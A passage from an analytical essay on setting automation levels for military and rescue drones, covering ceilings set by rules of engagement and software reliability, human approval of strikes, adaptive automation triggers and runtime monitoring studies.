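PACT also relies on conditions that the pilot agrees to before the flight, so Taylor did not object to planning ahead. But releasing chaff too early only wastes metal strips, while a strike based on an outdated criterion can kill people.

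White (2001), writing about uncrewed combat air vehicles at the British defence research company QinetiQ, had already argued in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* that how an operator and an aircraft share decisions depends on political constraints as well as on how intelligent the system is. He also wanted an interface with variable autonomy, so that the operator could work with the aircraft instead of just sending it commands and receiving its data.

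QinetiQ later tested something similar in flight. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* describes a trial for the Ministry of Defence in which a converted BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for a drone, accompanied by several simulated ones. The operator directed the group at a strategic level through a simulated attack on a moving target, while software coordinated the aircraft and ran their sensors and weapons. In June 2020, QinetiQ paired a helicopter with a drone over Salisbury Plain (QinetiQ, 2020). An operator in the helicopter could monitor the drone's pictures or let it search for and identify potential targets by itself.

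These demonstrations are good evidence that engineers can build a drone with adjustable automation levels. The harder problem is choosing a level when the rules of engagement, trust in target recognition and the operator's alertness point to different ones. Reising and Taylor assumed that operators would always be in the loop "in some fashion", which leaves most of that problem unsolved.

### Why a weighted score can break the rules

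One obvious method is to score each factor, weight the scores by importance, and add them up. Suppose a planner does this for weapon release on an armed drone, using the ten-level scale. The rules require an operator to authorise each shot, so they allow level 5 at most. The recognition software has done very well in tests against this kind of target, and the planner thinks it could support level 9. The operator is alert enough to supervise level 7.

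| Factor | Highest level it supports | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Recognition software | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Operator's alertness | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **7.0** |

At level 7 the drone fires and then tells the operator, which the rules of engagement forbid. Choosing that level treats good target recognition software as a substitute for the missing permission.

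The planner might respond by giving the rules more weight. With weights of 0.7 for the rules, 0.2 for the software and 0.1 for alertness, the score is 6.0, which is management by exception and still forbidden. Any weight below 1 for the rules leaves the score above 5 in this case, because a weighted average is higher than its lowest member unless all the members that carry weight are equal. Rounding down would hide the problem in some cases, but a force shouldn't depend on rounding to keep its weapons within the rules.

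Averaging also treats the levels as evenly spaced, but the steps between them differ in kind, so a score of 5.5 has no clear meaning.

Some planners would multiply the factors instead of adding them, so that a zero for the rules makes the whole score zero. This works if the rules can only score 0 or 1, but then the rules are already acting as a ceiling. If they can score 0.5 for "allowed with approval", a high score for target recognition can offset the restriction again.

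### Taking the lower limit

The alternative is to find the highest level that the rules allow, R, and the highest level that the evidence about the software supports, S. The ceiling C is the lower of the two:

C = min(R, S)

For the armed drone above, the ceiling C is 5. Neither better software nor a more alert operator would raise it. If the software supported only level 3, the ceiling would be 3, however permissive the rules were.

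R comes from reading the orders one task at a time. S takes more work because it depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how often the software makes one. Suppose the software draws 40 boxes an hour and, because targets are rare on this road, only 15% are right. The other 34 are wrong. If software points the camera at each box for 10 seconds, the wrong ones use just under 6 minutes of camera time per hour. Most forces could accept that, so S might be 7 for pointing the camera. The same 34 errors would be intolerable if each box led to an attack.

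The rules of engagement and the target recognition software limit how much the drone may do, but the operator's alertness also limits how much work can be left to them. Setting automation to the lowest level indicated by any of the three factors would therefore work badly when the operator is drowsy, because it would give more of the work to the person least able to do it.

So alertness should come second. Once the planner knows the ceiling, they can check whether this operator, in her present state, can do her part of the task at each level at or below it. If she can do her part at several levels, the planner can choose the one that keeps her most usefully occupied. If she can't do it at any of them, the task can't go ahead with that operator under those conditions.

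A ceiling tends to be too low when the estimates are uncertain, because the lower of two noisy estimates is more likely to be an underestimate. Suppose the true values of R and S are both 6, and independent errors make each estimate either 5 or 7 with equal probability. The lower estimate will be 5 three-quarters of the time and 7 otherwise, so it will average 5.5. A single overcautious estimate can also restrict a system that is good in every other way.

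For weapons, that bias is usually worth accepting, though it can also put people in danger. After the second Patriot shootdown, the requirement for specific permission protected friendly aircraft but would have left troops badly exposed to further ballistic missiles. If a low ceiling is dangerous in some foreseeable case, the people who write the rules should make a narrow exception for that case beforehand. A scoring formula is a poor way to do this, because nobody has to take responsibility for the exception.

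### Where weighting makes sense

Most of what a drone does involves no force, and there a ceiling can throw away useful information. Suppose a drone is mapping flood damage, and the planner has to choose between level 5 and level 7 for changing its route. Both are legal and safe. At level 5 the operator approves each change, while at level 7 the drone changes course and tells her. The planner rates both options from 0 to 10:

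| Consideration | Weight | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left for watching the video | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Quality of the route | 0.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Ease of correcting a bad route | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Weighted score** | | **6.2** | **8.0** |

Level 7 is worse on two of the three considerations but still comes out ahead, which is sensible because several more minutes of attention to the video are worth a slightly longer route. The numbers are guesses, so the planner should check how much the answer depends on them. If the last two considerations keep the same weights relative to each other, level 7 stays ahead until the weight on video time falls below about 0.22, so the planner can be quite wrong about the weights and still make the right choice.

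Even here, airspace boundaries remain ceilings, because no amount of time saved justifies flying into an airliner's path. The planner also has to recognize when an unarmed drone is involved in the use of force. If its pictures go straight to a crew that is about to strike, its imagery analysis is part of the decision to use force and needs a ceiling.

### Two published methods

NASA had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when it was designing flight software for a new crewed spacecraft. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a questionnaire for setting the level of each function separately. A later thesis, *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, calls the method FLOAAT, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool.

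The engineers first sort each function into one of four types: observe, orient, decide or act. The types come from military theorist John Boyd's OODA loop and roughly match the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. Each type has its own scale of eight levels. On the "act" scale, the system needs human consent to act at level 3, gives the human a limited time to veto at levels 4 and 5, and acts without waiting at levels 6 to 8.

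The example questionnaire covers a "decide" function and has 35 questions, most of them answered on a five-point scale. Some deal with trust, such as how well a person can understand the function and whether they could find their own solution after overriding the computer. Others deal with costs and benefits, such as how much code the function needs and how little time there is to perform it. A "high" answer favours more autonomy on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder for someone to steer the result towards the level they already wanted.

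The first version of Proud and colleagues' method combined all the answers into a single level. They came to see this as a major flaw, because a system's efficiency doesn't matter if its users won't trust it. They split the result into a trust limit and a cost/benefit limit, and designers use the lower of the two. To set a higher level, designers have to raise that limit, perhaps by testing and training to increase trust or by making the function cheaper to build.

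This is probably the best precedent for using a ceiling, because the engineers started with a combined score and abandoned it. Two separate limits also let the designer see whether to buy better software or train the users, which isn't clear from a single score of 5.

FLOAAT would still need changes before anyone used it for weapons. Neither of its limits is a legal one. Each limit is also still calculated from weighted answers, so many good answers about trust can reduce the effect of a very bad one. The exception is the question of whether a function needs a human override, where a "yes" directly restricts the permitted levels. But at levels 6 and 7 the human can override only after the computer has acted, which may be soon enough to correct a course but is too late once a missile has hit.

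The 2003 version also lacked calibration, so a questionnaire result of 5 didn't necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. Proud and colleagues could use the tool mainly to compare functions with one another. Functions during ascent, when time is short, came out more autonomous than those in other phases of flight, and "decide" functions came out least autonomous. These results fit what engineers already expected, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the tool makes a spacecraft safer.

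The other well-known method is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes an uncrewed system by the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human help. Users can choose a model based on measurements, which gives detailed scores, or one based on key definitions, which gives broader categories.

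ALFUS is useful because it assesses autonomy for a specific mission and environment. But it measures what a system can do, so a high score doesn't mean that a force is permitted to use that ability. For an armed drone, an ALFUS assessment could help a force estimate S, the limit from the software. R would still have to come from the law and the orders for the operation.

### One patrol in three situations

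The following patrol is invented, and the procedure is only an illustration of how the factors fit together. No experiment has tested it, and the levels would differ with other rules, software and crews. The planner takes one task at a time:

1. Find the highest level the rules allow for the task.
2. Find the highest level that tests of the software support in the present conditions.
3. Take the lower of the two as the ceiling.
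4. Look for a level at or below the ceiling at which the operator can do her part.
5. If there isn't one, change the crew or the tempo, or withhold force.

Suppose an armed drone is monitoring a road near a village at night. The rules allow force only after a person has identified the target, a commander has approved the strike and the operator has authorised the weapon's release.

| Situation | Task | Rules allow | Software supports | Ceiling | State of the operator | Level chosen |
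|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance only | Pointing the camera | 10 | 7 | 7 | Rested, with little to do | 4 |
| Uncertain identification | Identifying a truck | 4 | 3 | 3 | Alert | 3, and no strike |
| Approval from a drowsy operator | Releasing the weapon | 5 | 6 | 5 | Unable to judge reliably | None |

**Surveillance only.** At ten in the evening nobody is considering a strike. The rules don't restrict who points the camera, and the software could do it at level 7, though this would waste a few minutes an hour. But the planner chooses level 4, at which the software suggests where to look and the operator moves the camera. With 40 boxes an hour, she has something to inspect about every 90 seconds, and she learns what normally happens on the road. This should help her resist the vigilance decrement, though the evidence for such remedies is mixed. On a busier night, level 7 might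 be better because she would need the time for other things.

Suppose a truck stops beside a culvert at two in the morning and two men start unloading it. The software gives "military truck" a score of 0.93. The rules of engagement allow the software to suggest a label (level 4) but require a person to make the identification. A tarpaulin covers most of the truck, and nobody has tested the software on covered vehicles from this height. The planner therefore drops to level 3, where the screen shows several possible labels so that the operator doesn't start from a single confident one.

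The operator is fully alert, but she can't learn whom the men work for just by watching the picture. She has to keep watching and ask for other evidence, such as a report from troops nearby. Until someone has identified the target, the rules don't permit a weapon release at any automation level, so the level set for release is irrelevant.

Waiting is risky because the men could be planting a bomb, and the truck may leave before anyone finds out. If the men turn out to be an immediate threat to somebody, a different part of the rules may give the commander authority to act on their conduct. That would be a new decision based on new facts, and the 0.93 would still be as weak as before.

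**A required approval from a drowsy operator.** By half past four, troops on the ground have established that the truck is carrying weapons for an enemy unit. The commander has weighed the likely harm to civilians and is ready to approve a strike. The tracking software has followed the truck without a mistake, and the planner thinks the software could support level 6. But the rules still require the operator's authorisation, so the level can be no higher than 5.

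But the operator has been on duty for ten hours, has just missed two of three practice targets, and is slow to answer radio calls. At level 5 or below, the strike depends on her to notice if something has changed, such as a child walking up to the truck, and there is no good reason to think she would. Level 6 would let the drone strike without her answer unless she stopped a countdown. The rules forbid that, and it would be a bad idea even if they allowed it, because a drowsy operator is no better at stopping a countdown than at judging a proposal.

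Both simpler methods set the wrong level here. If the planner rates the drowsy operator's alertness at 2 and uses the original weights, the score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.8. This rounds to level 5, so the drone would ask her for approval and fire when she gave it. Taking the lowest of the three numbers gives level 2, at which she would have to choose from a full list of options by herself.

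The planner has to change something other than the level. A rested operator could take over, provided she has time to learn what has happened on the road before she decides whether to strike. If the truck is likely to stay where it is, the crew could also delay, handing the first operator's other jobs to someone else while they wait for her replacement. If neither is possible, the force should withhold the strike.

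Withholding the strike may let the weapons reach the enemy and kill soldiers the next day. It would be dishonest to ignore that risk. The risk is a strong reason to have a second operator available before the patrol begins, but it doesn't make the drowsy operator's approval more informative.

### When approval becomes a formality

One objection is that this procedure relies heavily on level 5. Even a rested operator may approve whatever appears on the screen because she is busy, trusts the software or has a commander waiting. Requiring her approval would then delay the strike by a few seconds without protecting anyone.

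Some evidence for this comes from outside the Patriot cases. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that early in the war staff often spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The sources put the program's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the sources are right, an officer spending 20 seconds on each person could approve strikes on 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked.

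Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, made a more general version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight those policies expect of them, and that requiring it can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had earlier described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an accident takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve a strike could easily be blamed in this way.

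A force can't detect a careless operator by counting approvals. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are right. A perfect operator approves those 95 and rejects the other 5, while a careless one rejects 5 at random and approves the rest. Both approve 95%, but the careless operator lets through an average of 4.75 of the 5 mistakes.

Slipping wrong proposals into simulator sessions can tell the two apart, but it takes a fair number of them. An operator who rejects all 20 of 20 wrong proposals may still accept up to about 14% of them in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that she accepts fewer than 5% would take about 60 rejections in a row. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of mistake tested, and it might not carry over to real missions if she guessed that she was being tested.

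Green's argument is strongest against a force that writes "human approval required" in an order and does nothing else. It is a much weaker reason to drop the requirement. When approval is required, even a careless operator's weapon will not fire if she falls asleep or the link drops. The requirement also limits attacks to the pace at which a person can click through approvals, although that may be little protection if the pace is 180 an hour.

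The better response is to count approval as level 5 only when the operator can refuse in practice. She needs enough time, some information besides the software's label, and the authority to stop the strike without having to persuade anyone first. The analysts in Florida who noticed children in the Uruzgan convoy had the information but lacked the authority. If any of these is missing, the weapon is in practice working at level 6 or 7, whatever level the order specifies. If the rules set the ceiling at 5, the force then faces the same problem as with the drowsy operator, and it should supply what is missing or hold its fire.

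## Who should change the level during a mission, and on what signal?

On the night patrol, level 4 was right for the camera at 10 p.m. because the operator was rested and had little to do. By midnight she might have three vehicles to follow and no time to move the camera by hand. The level should then go up, and come back down when the road empties. The operator makes these changes under adaptable automation, while the machine makes them under adaptive automation, in response to something it measures.

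*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a trade-off between unpredictability and extra work. An operator may not expect a change the machine makes, and may resent it if she is proud of her manual skill. Changing the level herself avoids both problems but gives her another job, usually when she is already busy. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski) suggests that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect that job. A drowsy operator may not notice that anything needs changing.

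### Calling a play

Christopher Miller, an American human factors researcher, developed an approach called Playbook to make delegation quicker. The name comes from team sports, where players agree on plays in advance and can start one during the game with a word or two. A drone operator might call "watch this junction". Under this prearranged play, software plans the route and points the camera, the operator labels the vehicles, and nobody uses a weapon. She can add conditions, such as staying north of the river, and the planning software fills in the rest or reports that no plan meets them.

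Calling one play can therefore set the automation levels for several tasks at once, and the operator knows those levels because she chose the play. Commanders and lawyers can also check a play before the mission, which they can't do with settings that someone improvises during it.

In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. People generally did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they could use only one method. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this evidence preliminary and don't assume that the benefit would hold under heavy workload and stress. A play also covers only situations that somebody foresaw, and an operator in a hurry may call the closest one even if it doesn't quite fit.

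### Five kinds of trigger

If the machine changes the level, it needs a signal that tells it when to do so. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five kinds: mission events, the operator's performance, her physiological state, a model of her workload, and combinations of these.

The software can change the level when a mission event on a prepared list occurs. For warships, de Greef and Arciszewski propose that the system step in if the crew has not identified an approaching aircraft by a set range. For a surveillance drone, the event might be coming within 3 kilometres of closed airspace. That gives 60 seconds' warning at 50 metres per second but 100 seconds at 30, so a threshold in seconds would make the warning time more consistent.

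Event triggers are fast, and a crew can learn them beforehand. But they can't respond to an event that nobody listed or to changes in the operator's condition. A related method sets the level by how much work there is. In a 1997 experiment by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers used a tool for planning descents. Their pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

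**Operator performance.** The system can measure how many events the operator notices or how quickly she responds, and offer help when the result falls below a threshold such as 50%. This is the most direct measure, but collecting enough data can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. Laboratories speed it up by adding an artificial second task, but this would be unsuitable for a busy crew.

De Greef and Arciszewski avoid the extra task by having the ship's computer label every aircraft and vessel independently. If its labels increasingly differ from the operator's, she may be falling behind. This method assumes the software's labels are correct, which is risky for target recognition. Where targets are rare and most of the software's reports are false, an operator who correctly rejected the false ones would constantly differ from the software and appear overloaded. The system might then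 hand identification to the software, even though the software was making the mistakes.

A program can estimate the operator's workload from physiological signals such as heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, and turn on automated help when the estimate rises from "normal" to "high". Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo value these signals for their speed, while de Greef and Arciszewski object that the body reacts only after the workload has risen. Both can be right, because heart rate may change after the screen has filled with traffic but before the operator has missed enough events to lower her score. She may also show strain when she is coping well through extra effort, and the detectors are often inaccurate for individual people.

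**Models of the operator.** Software can instead estimate how busy the operator is from the tasks she has. A model by the Dutch researcher Mark Neerincx uses the share of her time that tasks occupy, how much thought they need and how often she must switch between them. People should not be occupied more than about 70% to 80% of the time.

De Greef and Arciszewski tested whether simple counts could stand in for these quantities by having 18 students monitor 9, 19 or 34 aircraft and ships on a simulated naval display. The students' ratings of their own workload rose significantly with each increase. The number of objects behaving suspiciously also rose, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of difficulty. A model based on such counts would also produce the same estimate for a rested operator as for one in her tenth hour on duty.

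Combining signals can make each one less ambiguous, but the result depends on how the system combines them. Suppose two signals each detect 80% of the minutes when the operator is overloaded and give false alarms in 10% of other minutes, and that their errors are independent. A system that waits for both signals would detect 64% of overloaded minutes and give false alarms in 1% of the others. A system that acts on either signal would detect 96% but give false alarms in 19%.

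De Greef and Arciszewski also report a trial of a mixed trigger, based mostly on performance, with eight Dutch naval officers and assistants. The participants performed clearly better with adaptive help than without it, but did not feel that their workload was lower. The trial compared adaptive help with a system that never adapted, so it can't show whether the timing of the help mattered.

### The 2009 experiment

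To test the timing, an experiment needs a group that gets the same help on a fixed schedule. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, included such a condition. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes, with one drone and one ground robot. They had four subtasks:

- label 20 possible targets found by the drone, within six seconds each;
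- restart or reroute the ground robot, which stopped seven times;
- acknowledge their own call sign on the radio and answer questions about the situation;
- press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, which happened eight times.

In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, automatic target recognition took over the labelling halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the radio task. In the table, the workload ratings cover the whole mission and the other results cover the second half.

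| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive aid did significantly better than static aid on every measure here except the questions. The paper reports a 54% improvement in noticing map changes in one passage and 34% in another. The improvement calculated from the percentages in the table is about 35%, or 15 percentage points.

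But the two kinds of aid were almost the same in practice. Each participant flew four adaptive missions, and the trigger withheld the aid in only four of the 64 flown in all. In the other 60, the participant got the same help at the same minute as in a static mission. Parasuraman and colleagues credit adaptive aid with responding to individual differences. The gain may be real, but this doesn't explain a large gain when the aid was the same in nearly every mission, so the cause is unclear.

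Four events are also too few to judge anyone reliably. If the events are independent, a person who notices half of all changes in the long run would still notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time, and would get help she didn't need. Someone who notices only a quarter would pass the test about 26% of the time.

This uncertainty also weakens a second finding. In one set of missions, three participants passed the test and did not get the aid, and the 13 who got it then caught up with them. The paper presents this as an effect of the aid. Some of the catching up would probably have happened anyway, because people who do unusually well on four events tend to do less well on the next four.

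The aid stayed on until the end of each mission, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a system takes help away again.

### Help triggered by the body

In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell published a better test of when to help operators. They trained a neural network to recognise high workload from the physiological signals of people supervising simulated drones. Help given when the network detected high workload improved performance more than help given at random times. The help also worked better when the researchers chose the difficulty level that counted as high for each operator, instead of using a group average.

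The random condition makes this stronger evidence that a trigger can pick useful moments, but it doesn't show that the method would work in a control station week after week. Someone would have to fit the sensors every shift and keep retuning the program. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo noted in the same year that nobody had reliably demonstrated such measures in rugged field conditions.

### Software that lowers its own level

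A machine can also monitor its own reliability. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for small rescue drones that search rivers for people. The recognition software would analyse each frame several times, with a random part of its network switched off each time, and the spread of the answers would show how uncertain it was. Another program would tag the weather, light and terrain, and compare them with the conditions in the training pictures.

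The drone would then follow three rules:

- If the software's confidence is above a threshold and its reliability seems normal, the drone starts tracking the person and tells the operator.
- If its confidence is above the threshold but it is too uncertain, or the conditions are unfamiliar, the drone asks the operator for permission to track.
- If its confidence is somewhat below the threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and continues what it was doing.

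On the ten-level scale, the second rule lowers tracking from level 7 to level 5. In the paper's example, the software detects a person with a confidence of 0.43, above the threshold of 0.4. The drone would normally start tracking, but it is snowing and the training pictures included little snow, so the decision goes to the operator, who can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures.

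Abraham and colleagues had built some of the parts, including the program that recognises weather, but had not assembled the whole system or fully validated it. They left the choice of thresholds to later experiments, so we can't tell from the paper whether the method would save more people or only interrupt the operator more often.

The three rules also don't help with people the software misses, because each applies only after a sighting. A fourth rule could tell the operator to search the picture whenever conditions are unfamiliar. When several drones need help at once, Abraham and colleagues would let some of them act autonomously until the operator is free. That is reasonable for deciding whether to follow a swimmer, but an armed drone would have to wait for the operator.

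Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how well software can recognise unfamiliar input, using a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. Another compared simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training pictures, and a third looked for unusual activity inside the program's neural network.

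The program made an error on about 202 of every 1,000 test pictures. Together the monitors rejected 97 of those, along with 311 that the program had handled correctly. If every rejection lowered the level and called the operator, about three-quarters of the calls would be unnecessary, and the monitors would still miss more than half of the errors.

A picture's resemblance to the training data only roughly predicted whether the program was right. In the heaviest simulated fog, the monitor that compared picture properties rejected about 95% of the pictures, although the program handled 71% of them correctly. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the program failed on 39% of the pictures, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the failures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use. No operators took part in the tests.

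Besides calling the operator, the drone could switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance, an option listed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). A surveillance drone could circle and record the scene for later study, which would be more useful than sending a question to an operator who is asleep.

Lowering the level is dangerous when somebody has to take over at once. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Disconnecting was reasonable because the speed readings were no longer reliable, but the startled pilots mishandled the aircraft, which stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Abraham and colleagues limit their method to tasks in which people have time to respond. Their drone also keeps flying itself while it waits for an answer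 about tracking.

### Lost track, rapid switching and late help

The more often a level changes, the more likely an operator is to act as if an earlier setting still applied. Researchers call this mode confusion. The Patriot director who ordered his launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode may have made this mistake.

A similar confusion destroyed an American border surveillance drone near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. The pilot's console locked up, so he switched control to the console beside it, where a lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine's fuel. He hadn't checked that the levers on the two consoles were in matching positions, and the switch shut off the engine. He didn't notice that the lever's function had changed, which happened without any change in the level of automation.

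A control station can reduce the risk by continuously showing the current level of every task and announcing each change. In the 2009 experiment, spoken and written messages announced the aid. Offering fewer levels also helps, since the operator has fewer to confuse. A force can test these measures by pausing a simulator at random and asking the operator what level each task is set to.

Automated help can switch on and off rapidly because it lowers the workload that triggered it. Suppose a system starts helping when tasks occupy more than 75% of the operator's time, and the help cuts this to 60%. If the help also stops below 75%, it will switch off almost as soon as it takes effect, her workload will rise, and the help will start again. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If the help stops only below 50%, it will stay on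 until the work itself eases. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the reduction in workload from the help, which is 15 percentage points here. Abraham and colleagues use hysteresis to stop brief noise in the video from changing the level. However, hysteresis may also keep the help on after the operator has become bored.

Every safeguard of this kind adds delay. Suppose a system needs 60 seconds of data to detect overload and waits another 20 to make sure it lasts. The operator then takes 10 seconds to approve the automation's help and 20 to adjust to it. The help becomes useful after 110 seconds, too late for a busy spell that lasts 90.

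A handover from software to a human can also come too late. Abraham and colleagues recount the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman. The software detected her six seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification, and it determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact. It wasn't designed to alert the driver, but an alert at that point would have been nearly useless, since a typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 4.6 seconds to take back control.

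Planned changes mostly avoid these delays. A crew knows well in advance when the drone will reach the village and when the shift will end, so it can change the level early enough to adjust.

### When the rules change in flight

A change in the rules of engagement can also alter the automation level during a mission. A commander has already decided on the change, so the crew only has to check that the order is genuine and that they understand where and when it applies. Workload is different because nobody can observe it directly, so a system has to estimate it and will sometimes be wrong.

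Software should never infer new rules of engagement from events. If troops near the road come under fire, a program trained on past missions might predict with 95% confidence that the commander will allow more force. If the drone acted on that prediction, it would be using force that nobody had authorized. Even if the 95% figure were accurate, the commander would have refused in one case out of twenty.

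Hysteresis and waiting periods should not apply to orders either. If an order lowers the maximum automation level for weapon release, the new limit applies as soon as the order arrives, even if a countdown is running and however busy the operator is. An order that permits a higher level doesn't require the level to change.

A drone that has lost its link can't receive new orders, so it may keep following rules that no longer apply. It is safest for permissions to expire at a set time and for prohibitions to stay in force until somebody lifts them.

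### Asking before raising the level

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that adaptive systems, at least at first, should not take decisions away from the operator. The system can ask for permission to raise the level, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. Asking makes operators more likely to accept adaptive automation, because they stay in charge. It also reduces mode confusion, because an operator who has just approved a change is likely to know about it.

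But answering a request takes attention, and if the trigger is working, the request arrives when the operator has little to spare. She can avoid this by consenting before take-off, as pilots do under a PACT contract. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army system that passed simulator and flight tests, also lets helicopter crews decide before the mission when automation should take over a task.

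A system that raises its own level unless the operator objects applies management by exception to the level itself. This is acceptable for pointing a camera. For weapon release it would be dangerous, even where the rules allow level 6, because an operator who had fallen asleep would not stop the change from level 5 to level 6 or the shot that followed.

In a few emergencies there is no time to ask permission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would let a system carry out specific tactical or safety responses on its own when it has to protect the crew. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes F-16 flight tests of such a system. It left the pilot in control while his commands were safe, and changed them as little as possible when they would have broken a limit on g-force, altitude or area. This exception suits flying because instruments can measure how close the aircraft is to each limit.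 The tests don't support letting a drone start an attack without permission, because instruments can't determine whether a person on the ground is a lawful target.
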